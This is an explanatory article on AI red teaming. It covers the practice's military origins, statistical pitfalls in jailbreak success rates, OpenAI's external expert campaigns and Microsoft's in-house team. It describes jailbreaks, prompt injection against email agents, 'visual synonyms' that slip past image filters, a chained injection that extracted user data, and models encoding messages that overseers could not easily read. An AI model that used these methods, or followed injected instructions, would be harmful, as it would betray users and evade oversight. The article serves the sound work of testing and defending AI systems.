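# Red teaming of AI systems: who does it, how it is organised, and how well AI critics find flaws

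## What red teaming is, who does it, and what an AI critic is

Red teaming is the practice of looking for flaws in a system by acting as its adversary. In AI red teaming, people or AI models try to make a model, or a product that contains one, do something its developer does not want, such as giving dangerous instructions, leaking private data, producing abuse or acting against its own user. Most of this work happens before release, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harm. A campaign is a single red-teaming effort with a set target, scope, team and period. A newer practice uses an AI critic, a model that reads another model's output and writes down what is wrong with it.

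### From war games to computer security

The "red" in red teaming comes from the Prussian army's tabletop war game of the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

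In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a team to find weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit against American missile submarines. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, attributes the programme's long survival to several things, including money, good staff, access to the details of the target, freedom to criticise, and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections. The board's chairman judged the record elsewhere in the Department of Defense "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence to the bureaucracy they were meant to challenge, and others were too far from decisions to have any influence. Any company that employs people to attack its own product runs both risks.

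Computer security took up the idea early. Infosec Institute's *The history of penetration testing* describes a 1972 report by James P. Anderson that set out steps for "tiger teams" to test whether outsiders could break into a computer system. Majumdar and colleagues say the National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified systems in the 1980s. The US standards agency, NIST, now defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP (2026).

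### What changes when the target is a model

A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a request on one run and fully comply with the same request on the next. This can make its flaws harder to reproduce than a hole in ordinary software, which a security tester can usually show again on demand. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%.

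*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. That study had reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. But it had drawn 392 answers per request for its own method and kept the most promising one, while the rival got one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, on 160 supposedly harmful requests without using any jailbreak. They made each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers vary a great deal, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier team had measured 31% with one try each. Some of the 160 requests were harmless (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), so neither percentage is a good measure of how safe the model was. The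 gap between them still illustrates how more tries raise the chance of at least one success, which is true of any model whose answers vary.

A flaw that appears on average once in a hundred tries has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a given hundred, so a short clean run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a small code change often closes a conventional security hole, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have spent over a decade trying to protect image classifiers from images altered to fool them, with little progress. When no fix is known, developers can put other defences around the model and make the attack harder to carry out.

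### The official definition, and two neighbouring tests

In October 2023, the US government's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". It says that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often do this testing, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The flaws it lists include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* notes that this definition is broader than the one used in security, because it covers more than security flaws and does not strictly require an attack. The definition lost its legal force when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025),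 but it remains a useful statement of the broad view.

Unlike red teaming, a benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to every model and scores the answers, so the models can be ranked. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, gives the example of a safety benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red teamers write their prompts for one model and change them as they go. If a story-telling request gets a bad answer, for example, they can try more requests of that kind. Because the prompts vary in this way, the results of two campaigns can rarely be compared, even within one company.

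Penetration testing is closer to AI red teaming. Security specialists try to break into a computer system, usually with the defenders' knowledge, and report the ways in. A security red team goes further by imitating a particular enemy, often without telling the defenders. Unlike either of these, an AI red team may have to check whether a chatbot gives harmful answers to, for example, a lonely teenager, which involves no break-in.

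### The four phases, and what one exercise needs

Ofcom divides a red-teaming campaign into four phases. The organisers first assemble a team and set objectives, which may be open-ended (any harm that turns up) or targeted at one kind of harm. The team then writes attacks and enters them, by hand or with automated tools. Next it analyses the outputs, commonly by calculating the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produced the harm. Last, the firm acts on the findings by retraining the model, adding filters or delaying release. Experts told Ofcom that firms find this last phase difficult and sometimes skip it in their hurry to launch. A determined attacker might continue for more than 20 exchanges, but one expert said that firms are less likely to fix flaws that take that long to reach, because ordinary users seldom go that far.

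Ofcom uses a hypothetical case to show the resources red teaming requires. A social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and needs to know whether it will produce content about eating disorders. The 12-person team has one AI specialist, one specialist in the harm being tested and ten technologists. Preparing for the first attack takes 43 person-days, which covers choosing the team, agreeing what counts as harmful and inventing users to imitate, such as a child who drifts towards the subject from fitness videos and another who already has an eating disorder and searches for content about it. The team writes prompts by hand and uses a language model to vary them until there are 10,000. Running the attacks takes 55 person-days, analysing the results 30 and writing the report 15.

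The total is 143 person-days for one type of harm in one product, and attacking accounts for less than two-fifths of it. The total excludes repairs and computing, which Ofcom expects to be a minor cost for most services. Ofcom expects a second exercise to cost less than the first. These figures are the regulator's estimates for a fictional firm, and it found no company that publishes the full cost of a real campaign.

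### Who tests

What a red team can find depends on what it can see. With black-box access testers see only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of its internals, and white-box access opens all of them. The arrangements vary from one campaign to the next, but the usual pattern is this:

| Who tests | Who pays | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Invited outside experts | The developer, often by the hour | Outputs of a version not yet released |
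| In-house red team | The developer, as salary | Up to white-box access, plus the software around the model |
| Crowdworkers and contract firms | The developer, by the hour or by contract | Outputs only, often through a chat window |
| Public contestants | Sponsors, through prizes or bounties; some people volunteer | Outputs only |
| Government testers | The taxpayer | Whatever the developer agrees to, often including unreleased versions |
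| Independent evaluators | Donors, or the developer | Anything from the public product to internal access by agreement |
| AI auditors (models that probe other models in conversation) | Whoever runs them | The target's answers, and more if the developer allows it |

Red teamers' pay varies, as does their access. Ofcom cites rates of about $100 an hour for the outside experts who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and $15 to $20 for crowdworkers Anthropic hired.

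Most of the red teaming in the table depends on developers' money and permission. Ofcom found that developers, the firms deploying their models, or evaluators hired by those firms appear to do most red teaming. Some developers forbid outsiders to red-team their models and threaten to close the accounts of those who do, and many do not publish what their own teams find. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) adds that non-disclosure agreements often hide the work from researchers who want to study it. The public therefore sees only some of the results, usually chosen by the developers, who have the most to lose.

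### The dispute over the word

Practitioners disagree about what red teaming is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while a risk manager compared it to content moderation done in advance. Ofcom defines it narrowly, as entering prompts into a model to see whether it produces harmful content.

Majumdar and colleagues think this narrow usage has lost the purpose of red teaming, which they see as thinking critically about a whole undertaking. Prompting a finished model is a small part of that, which they call the micro level. Their macro level covers seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, and at retirement it asks what will happen to the stored data. This broader view has some precedent, since the Defense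 Science Board already counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams in 2003. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their programme would require organisational change, and that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

Sinha and colleagues also want to test whole systems, for the more practical reason that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and a system with proper controls can be secure even if some of its parts are not. If that is right, attacking a model alone cannot show whether the product is secure. Sinha and colleagues cite a literature review that found no paper on AI red teams reporting a pre-engagement stage, in which security teams settle their "rules of engagement" (scope, limits, disclosure and legal protection),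 and no paper on conventional red teams reporting an attack on an AI component. They also set out the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own bounty schemes and centres for reporting flaws. They reply that real attackers ignore the distinction, which is convincing for theft and sabotage but weaker where there is no attacker, as when a chatbot gives an ordinary user false medical advice.

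If a design review, a data audit and an afternoon of hostile prompts all count as red teaming, readers learn almost nothing when a developer says it has red teamed a model. Defenders of the broad usage overlook this problem. It seems better to require that someone act as an adversary, but to allow the target to be as large as the whole product. An attack on a model alone would then count, as long as nobody presents the result as an assessment of the system built around it.

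### Critic models, recall and precision

A red teamer tries to make a model fail, while a critic model reviews existing output, such as a program, an essay or a chain of reasoning, and writes comments on its faults. OpenAI's CriticGPT, for example, looks for bugs in code. Critic models are meant to support scalable oversight, the term researchers use for methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well on their own.

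Recall and precision measure how good such a reviewer is. Recall is the share of real flaws it finds, and precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real. Suppose a program contains 10 bugs and the critic makes 12 comments, 6 of which correctly identify different bugs. Its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its precision is 6 out of 12, or 50%. The programmer has read 6 false alarms and will ship the other 4 bugs unless somebody else catches them.

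Precision and recall are each easy to improve if the other is allowed to fall. If the same critic were told to mention everything remotely suspicious, it might make 30 comments and catch 9 of the 10 bugs, raising recall to 90% but lowering precision to 30%. A critic that commented on every line would flag every bug but not help anyone find them, so a claim about recall means little unless precision is reported too.

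### Why a red team's recall is unknown

The example works because somebody knows there are 10 bugs. Researchers can arrange this by planting the bugs themselves, or by having experts check a short program until they are satisfied they have found them all. A red team testing a new model can often estimate the precision of its reports by rerunning each attack and checking whether the output breaks the rules, though people will disagree about borderline cases. But the team cannot calculate recall, because it does not know how many flaws the model has, so fifty confirmed flaws might be most of them or a tiny fraction.

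More red teaming does not reveal how many flaws a system has in total. Ofcom notes that people can use these models in infinitely many ways, and concludes that red teamers will never discover every vulnerability. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the field appears to aim for "coverage" of a system's entire "harm surface" but lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. It is also unclear what counts as one flaw. If a thousand rewordings of one trick all work, a team could count one flaw or a thousand. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the trick as a class and each working version as a separate vulnerability, which makes the records clearer but does not help estimate the total.

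A red-teaming campaign can provide what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". One reproducible failure shows that the flaw exists, however few people looked for it. If the team finds nothing, that shows only that it did not succeed with the access and time it had.

Statisticians have a partial remedy, which is to have two teams search separately and then compare their lists. If each finds 20 flaws and 10 appear on both lists, the first team has caught half of what the second found. If it also caught half of everything, there are about 40 flaws in all, and the two teams together have found 30. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, teams read the same papers and try the same tricks first, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. It also misses flaws that only a virologist or a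 native speaker of Bengali would notice, if neither team includes one.

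## OpenAI's invited outside experts

OpenAI has invited outside experts to test its major releases since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. It had made only preliminary risk assessments of two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the company's own account of the practice in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. They want outsiders to find risks that staff have not thought of, get past the existing safeguards, and bring knowledge of fields such as law, medicine and regional politics. They also expect an outside opinion to make the results more credible, because it reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

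OpenAI's employees test the models too. This internal red team can go first and suggest where the external one should look. It can also do work that outsiders can't do because of trade secrets or legal problems.

### Choosing the testers

OpenAI starts planning from what it does not yet know about a model and the threats it has in mind. Staff look at early test results, the kinds of content that caused problems before, and the new model's likely uses. They then write questions for each area they want tested, ideally covering "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For cybersecurity, they might ask whether the model can find exploitable bugs or write scam emails aimed at a particular victim, and how much time, skill and money this would save an attacker. For medicine, they might ask whether the new model is more overconfident than the last one or invents more citations.

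OpenAI chooses testers largely according to the questions it wants them to investigate. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the possibility that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. Staff also consider testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms.

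Some areas need few human testers because they already have a good benchmark. Ahmad and colleagues say outside experts are most valuable when a model can do something new and nobody is sure what a benchmark should measure. Their examples include DALL-E's ability to redraw part of a picture, models that run code, and the improved reasoning of o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering.

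OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they know how they built the model and see the early results. The experts can then add areas or refine the questions. But if nobody at OpenAI thinks of a field, the red team will probably include no one from that field to point out the gap.

### Which version the experts test

OpenAI also has to decide which version of the model to hand over. It may be a checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model at one point in its training, or it may be the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues compare four stages of access:

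| What the experts get | What they can find out | What they cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint without safeguards | Which risky abilities are emerging, early enough to influence later training | The model's full abilities, or how safe the product will be |
| A checkpoint with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and which abilities the later training has added | How safe the product will be |
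| An unreleased model with safeguards in it and around it | Whether some of the outer filters hold as well | Possibly, how well OpenAI detects abuse and enforces its rules |
| The released product | How the whole system behaves, including enforcement and connected tools | Anything in time to protect the first users |

Testing a model without safeguards may not reveal the worst it can do. The model can look weaker than it is because it has not yet had the later training that makes it useful and easy to instruct. Engineers may also have to set it up specially, since it is not a standard product. Any flaws the experts find may be gone by the time the model is ready, which would make the findings of little use. Testing later gives a more accurate picture of the product but leaves less time to fix flaws.

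Another drawback of testing only the finished product is that one safeguard can hide the failure of another. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found an example when it tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders for dangerous sequences. With all the production safeguards on, the model never helped, because filters around it blocked every request.

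An early version that OpenAI supplied with the biological filters off refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier models had refused all of them without the filters. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and carried on, but SecureBio points out that the methods the model suggested could still work on the dangerous one. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request with the filters off. The fix matters because a jailbreak might get past the filters, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. A tester with only the finished product would have recorded 100% refusals and missed the problem.

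### Instructions, interface and the written record

Testers receive a description of the model, its known limits and its existing safeguards, along with guidance on what to test and how to report findings. When OpenAI is looking for unfamiliar risks, it often lets testers explore freely. For o1, it asked experts to look for possible risks and work out which new ones the model might pose in their fields. In more structured campaigns, OpenAI chooses the subjects and threats in advance.

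The interface also affects what people find. Programmers can automate many tests through the API, the connection that other software uses to reach a model. The ordinary app shows more accurately what a customer would experience. OpenAI also uses feedback platforms that display several answers side by side and ask the tester set questions about them. A form that leads testers through specific tasks gives tidier data than a chat window, which encourages exploration.

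For each finding, testers usually record:

- the prompt and the model's answer, or the whole conversation
- the category of harm
- a risk rating, such as low, medium or high
- notes on how they chose the rating and anything else needed to understand the problem

A doctor testing medical advice, for example, might record a question about a child's fever and the model's answer, file it under medicine and rate the risk as high. The doctor might also explain in a note that the recommended dose was safe only for an adult. Without that explanation, an engineer at OpenAI might not see what was wrong. Ahmad and colleagues expect these records to become more complicated as conversations grow longer and models use other software, since a single prompt and answer can leave out most of what happened.

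### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

When a campaign ends, OpenAI staff check whether an existing policy covers each example. If one does, they decide whether the model broke it. If none does, they may write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

Outside experts testing GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can listen and speak, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. Written questions would not have revealed this. The behaviour could help with fraud or impersonation, and it was also a product fault, because the model was supposed to use one of its preset voices. OpenAI used the experts' data to develop safeguards and to build tests that detect when the model strays from the preset voice. Because the testers had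 a wide range of voices and accents, their data also helped OpenAI check how well GPT-4o performed for different speakers and whether it refused harmful requests from all of them.

DALL-E's testers found a weakness in its defences against sexually explicit images by using what OpenAI calls "visual synonyms", prompts that describe something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. A filter that searches for forbidden words may not block such a prompt. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system, but Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many visual synonyms still worked.

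For DALL-E 3, OpenAI turned some of the experts' findings into an automated test. Experts with an open-ended brief had found problems with misleading images, images of self-harm, and jailbreaks that produced sexual content. Staff chose some of these problems and had GPT-4 generate many more prompts, using the experts' prompts as examples.

In DALL-E 3, a language model turns what the user types into the request sent to the image generator, and it can refuse a prompt or remove the harmful part. The automated test checks this step by using a classifier based on GPT-4 to judge whether the language model refused each bad prompt or rewrote it enough to satisfy OpenAI's policy.

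OpenAI can rerun a test like this on later versions without recruiting the experts again, and the results are easier to compare than those of two separate campaigns. But the classifier checks only text, before DALL-E 3 generates an image, so a visual synonym might get past it for the same reason it gets past a word filter. GPT-4 also wrote the extra prompts and marked the results, so if it failed to detect some kind of harm, it could both leave that harm out of the prompts and miss it in the results.

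GPT-4's testers also found that the model could read and write Base64, a common way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This led OpenAI to test whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it. Two models with this ability might exchange messages that a person could not easily read.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI describes its campaigns in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with the model. The details vary a good deal from model to model.

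Ahmad and colleagues name the priority subjects for GPT-4 but don't give the number of experts or the dates. The results they list include the Base64 work and other tests prompted by the experts' findings.

The GPT-4o campaign is much better documented. OpenAI worked with more than 100 testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They tested the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024. The first phase had only 10 testers, who worked on early checkpoints still in development. Testers used an internal tool for the first three phases and the iPhone app for the last, so the campaign covered several of the stages of access described above. Testing through the API was continuing when OpenAI published the card.

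OpenAI gave organisations and individual experts access to early versions of the o1 series from early August to mid-September 2024. Testing of o1 itself began in October.

By 2026, OpenAI was relying heavily on specialist firms and automated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. Four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak it, using human testers and automated methods. They already knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards from working on earlier launches. The system card does not give the number of people who took part or how long they had.

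The four firms had grey-box access through a special API that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. This made it easier to look for weak points than in the ordinary product. OpenAI asked the firms to submit full records of their attacks so its staff could reproduce and fix any problem.

To judge how serious a jailbreak was, OpenAI first looked at how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked. If it unlocked any, OpenAI then checked how much it reduced the model's abilities, since a jailbroken model that can no longer write a working attack is less dangerous. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Testers screened jailbreaks on a small part of the benchmark before using all of it.

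The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, though they may still have got some forbidden answers. OpenAI's own searches during the same development effort found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The two results can't be compared fairly, because in much of the internal testing, testers could see the model's written reasoning and the safeguards' confidential rules, and OpenAI does not say whether its jailbreaks would have met the criteria it set for the outside firms. Even so, the firms' result clearly did not mean that there were no useful jailbreaks left to find.

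The automated part of this work now uses a great deal of computing time. One measured portion of the Astra testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI, excluding the computing time used by the attacking models. For GPT-5.6, released two months earlier, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 such hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. These totals indicate effort more than thoroughness, since OpenAI notes that better attack methods now achieve more with the same computing time.

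OpenAI also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, including virologists, about the biological threats that a more capable future model might pose. The experts helped OpenAI define the threats, choose what to measure, and extend its list of possible safeguards. The workshop was preparation for red teaming, so it is not evidence that Astra withstood testing by 25 experts.

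The clearest change after human testing concerns dots, the always-on agents based on Astra that OpenAI launched on 29 September. Dots can read email, manage calendars and shop for their users, which exposes them to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to divert it from its user's task. Internal and external testers set up realistic workplaces with invented data. They pretended to be colleagues, shopping sites or other agents, and tried to extract private information or get outsiders added to internal meetings.

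Those attempts failed, but early testing showed that dots needed to handle sensitive disclosures better and to seek the user's approval more reliably. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to stop and ask, and retested selected scenarios. The changes fixed the problems in those scenarios, even when the user had told the agent never to ask permission. Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI considered the risk acceptable because most of the attacks needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. It also considered that the attacks were often hard to reproduce.

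GPT-6.2 followed in November and included the fix that SecureBio had prompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) also relays that OpenAI adjusted which requests the model refuses after its resistance to jailbreaks had worsened.

### The limits OpenAI admits

Ahmad and colleagues admit some practical limits. Companies keep changing their models after release, so a campaign's findings can soon be out of date. Expert red teaming is also expensive, and smaller organisations may be unable to afford much of it. This is one reason OpenAI wants to turn findings into automated tests.

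Thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can hurt testers psychologically, especially if they belong to a group that the material targets. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Experts may also have their own research or business interests, and access to an unreleased model can give them an unfair advantage over competitors.

The records can be dangerous too, because criminals could use a new, working jailbreak. OpenAI therefore has to restrict who sees the records, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the findings.

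The hardest problem may be finding people who can judge the answers. As models become more knowledgeable, testers need more expertise to tell whether an answer about virology, for example, would really help someone do harm. Money can pay for more hours of testing, but very few people may be able to assess a particular answer. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated methods will save the experts' time for the cases where it matters most.

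### Who decides what to test and publish

One objection is that OpenAI chooses the testers, sets the scope, and decides what counts as a violation and what to publish. Testers who want to be invited back also have a reason not to be too difficult.

OpenAI has reasons to keep this control. Its staff know the model best at the start, some information is commercially or legally sensitive, and details of a successful attack could help others repeat it. OpenAI gives this last reason for publishing only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards.

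These are good reasons to withhold a working jailbreak, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of testers, the hours they worked, or how many serious problems they found and how many OpenAI fixed, since none of this would help an attacker much. OpenAI gave the number of testers and the dates for GPT-4o but not for the four firms that tested Astra.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose which versions they tested and when, the subjects covered, the testers' backgrounds, and some examples that influenced decisions, but they leave the choice to the developer. Their list omits what the developer decided not to act on, the findings an outsider would most want to see.

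Inviting outsiders reduces the conflict of interest somewhat, because they bring knowledge the company lacks and their salaries do not depend on the launch. The conflict remains while the company decides which of their findings matter. Ahmad and colleagues nearly concede this when they call for "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". OpenAI itself set the threshold for Astra's jailbreak tests. It does not name the four firms in its account of their work, whereas SecureBio published its findings on GPT-6.2 under its own name.

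## Microsoft's in-house red team

Microsoft employs a permanent internal red team that moves from product to product, whereas OpenAI recruits outside experts for each campaign. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar started Microsoft's team when hardly anyone did such work. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), he recalls a running joke that everyone in the field would fit in a 14-foot catamaran. CSO Online dates the team's start to 2019, but Microsoft's own accounts give 2018.

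### From attacking classifiers to testing chatbots

At first the team attacked machine learning systems much as security staff attack other software. It imitated hostile states and well-organised hackers, and looked for ways to steal data, tamper with a system or disable it. It also tried to fool classification models, for example by altering an input so that the model put it in the wrong category.

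OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Siva Kumar says the attacks his team had developed for earlier systems did not work on large language models, so the team had to rebuild its tools and methods. It also had to reconsider whom to imitate, because curious users with no special training had found many of the most important jailbreaks. The team now regularly imitates "a teenager with a potty mouth" as well as the spies and criminals it imitated before.

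*Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 Microsoft feature by Ray, describes how the red team joined with a second group at the company, led by Forough Poursabzi, that had been studying whether generative AI could harm people even when nobody was attacking it. The combined team now looks for both security holes and harm to society in the same campaign.

SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the team ran 80 campaigns on 100 products between 2021 and the start of 2025. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the team ran more than 100 campaigns in 2025 alone, about one and a half times as many as the year before.

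### How the team records a finding

The fullest account of the team's methods comes from its own members, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They break each finding into five parts. One of their published cases concerns an application that used generative AI to process video:

| Part | What the team records | The video case |
|---|---|---|
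| System | The model or the whole application under test | A video-processing application |
| Actor | The person the team imitates, hostile or not | A hostile user |
| Technique | The methods used, and the steps needed to repeat the attack | Scan the services behind the application, upload a specially made file, and watch the replies for details of internal systems |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | An outdated video component that an attacker could trick into sending requests to internal systems |
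| Impact | The harm that could follow | The attacker gains powers that an ordinary user should not have |

The flaw in this case was in FFmpeg, a free program that much software uses to handle video. Security specialists had known about this type of flaw long before chatbots existed. Asking the model harmful questions and grading its answers would not have revealed it.

The application's operators fixed the vulnerability by installing a secure version of FFmpeg, and they moved the video processing into an isolated environment with no network access. The second change is arguably more valuable because it also limits what an attacker could do with another flaw in the same component.

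Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact when planning a campaign, although it comes last in the scheme. A team that starts with the harm it fears is more likely to find something important than one that starts with a favourite attack.

The scheme fits less well when nobody is attacking. In another case, the team played distressed users, including one who spoke of self-harm, and examined how a chatbot replied over several turns. The actor was not malicious, the technique was ordinary conversation, and the impact was possible damage to the user's mental health. The team recorded the weakness as inadequate safety training, which gives an engineer much less to work with than the name of an outdated component. People can also disagree about whether a particular reply was a failure.

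### Test the product as well as the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from their campaigns, several of which concern how to organise the work. Like Sinha and colleagues, they expect attackers to use the easiest method that works, often a simple, hand-written prompt. They think researchers pay too much attention to white-box attacks that need a lot of computing power.

In one campaign, the team first used prompts in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions an application could call. It then used prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it extracted users' private data. A tester with access only to the model could have found that it followed the injected instructions but, with no private data to extract, could not have seen how serious this was.

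Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, told CSO Online that companies should "red team the entire car", not only the engine. An in-house team is well placed to test the whole system because its colleagues built most of it. Outside testers, even with early access to a model, may never see the databases and permissions that a customer will connect to it.

### Automate for coverage, keep people for judgement

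With dozens of products to test, the team could no longer do everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that sends prompts, varies them and scores the answers. Automation saves time and lets the team repeat an attack often enough to estimate how frequently it works.

The scoring is the weak point. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a language model can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content in an answer, but they trust it less to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical and biological weapons. Researchers elsewhere at Microsoft have since found serious problems with common red-teaming metrics and with using one AI system to mark another's answers. Microsoft acknowledges that such methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

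People therefore still choose the risks, devise attacks that cross several parts of a product, and judge answers when doing so takes expertise or a sense of how a reader would feel. To test for gender bias, for example, the team wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without giving anyone's gender. It sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times, because one picture could not reveal a pattern, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Software could have repeated the prompts, but a person had to think of the scenario.

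### Who is on the team

Security engineers do the older kinds of testing, such as scanning services and exploiting faulty software. Social scientists and language specialists look for other kinds of failure. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that his team includes a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in biological weapons. In 2024 Ray also listed a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, and said members spoke 17 languages between them, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu.

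The mix of professions helps because each can recognise harms that the others might miss. A security engineer may see nothing wrong with a warm reply to a grieving user, while a psychologist may notice that it encourages the user to depend on the chatbot.

Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's campaigns, has a background in cognitive neuroscience and national security consulting. In Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she says neuroscience helped her at first because attacking a chatbot resembles manipulating a person.

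Microsoft also has a conventional security red team, which remains separate. Pete Bryan, the AI red team's technical lead, expects AI agents to bring the two teams closer together, since an agent has the faults of both ordinary software and a model.

### Who fixes what the team finds

The AI red team finds problems, other staff measure how widespread they are, and product teams have to fix them. Westerhoff compares the three roles to the indicator light on a car's dashboard, the full examination and the mechanic. Ray describes the same process in 2024, when a finding went first to a measurement team, which assessed how serious a threat it was, and then to the people who could deal with it.

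This separation means the testers don't have to judge their own repairs, but they depend on others to act. In its account of the US Navy programme, the Defense Science Board credited a senior official who could order corrections. Westerhoff's team informs Microsoft's top executives directly, which is a similar advantage if the executives are willing to delay a launch.

Microsoft tests and retrains some models several times. While developing Phi-3, a family of small language models, it used what Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "break-fix" cycle, in which the red team attacked, the developers retrained the model and the red team attacked again. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, and don't expect such cycles to produce a model that nobody can break.

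The central team can't do this for everything Microsoft releases. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, about 25 for every campaign the red team ran in 2025. The two periods only partly overlap, and one campaign can cover several products, but most releases must have gone ahead without their own campaign. The red team focuses on new and high-impact technology, and product teams assess the rest themselves.

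A product's developers can do much of the testing themselves, even when the product is important. Copilot Cowork, released to all customers in June 2026, is an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. The AI red team helped identify the main risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the team building Cowork then ran tests tailored to those risks. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no figures and does not say higher than what. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions.

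The five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe show that the method can find serious faults. Their paper does not name the products involved, and it gives neither the total number of flaws found nor the share that product teams fixed, so it does not show how often Microsoft acts on the findings.

### Testing GPT-5 for an investor

The team also tests models that Microsoft did not build. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than 70 Microsoft experts spent several weeks testing checkpoints of its reasoning model. Microsoft said the model was among OpenAI's safest against several kinds of attack, including attempts to make it write malware or automate fraud.

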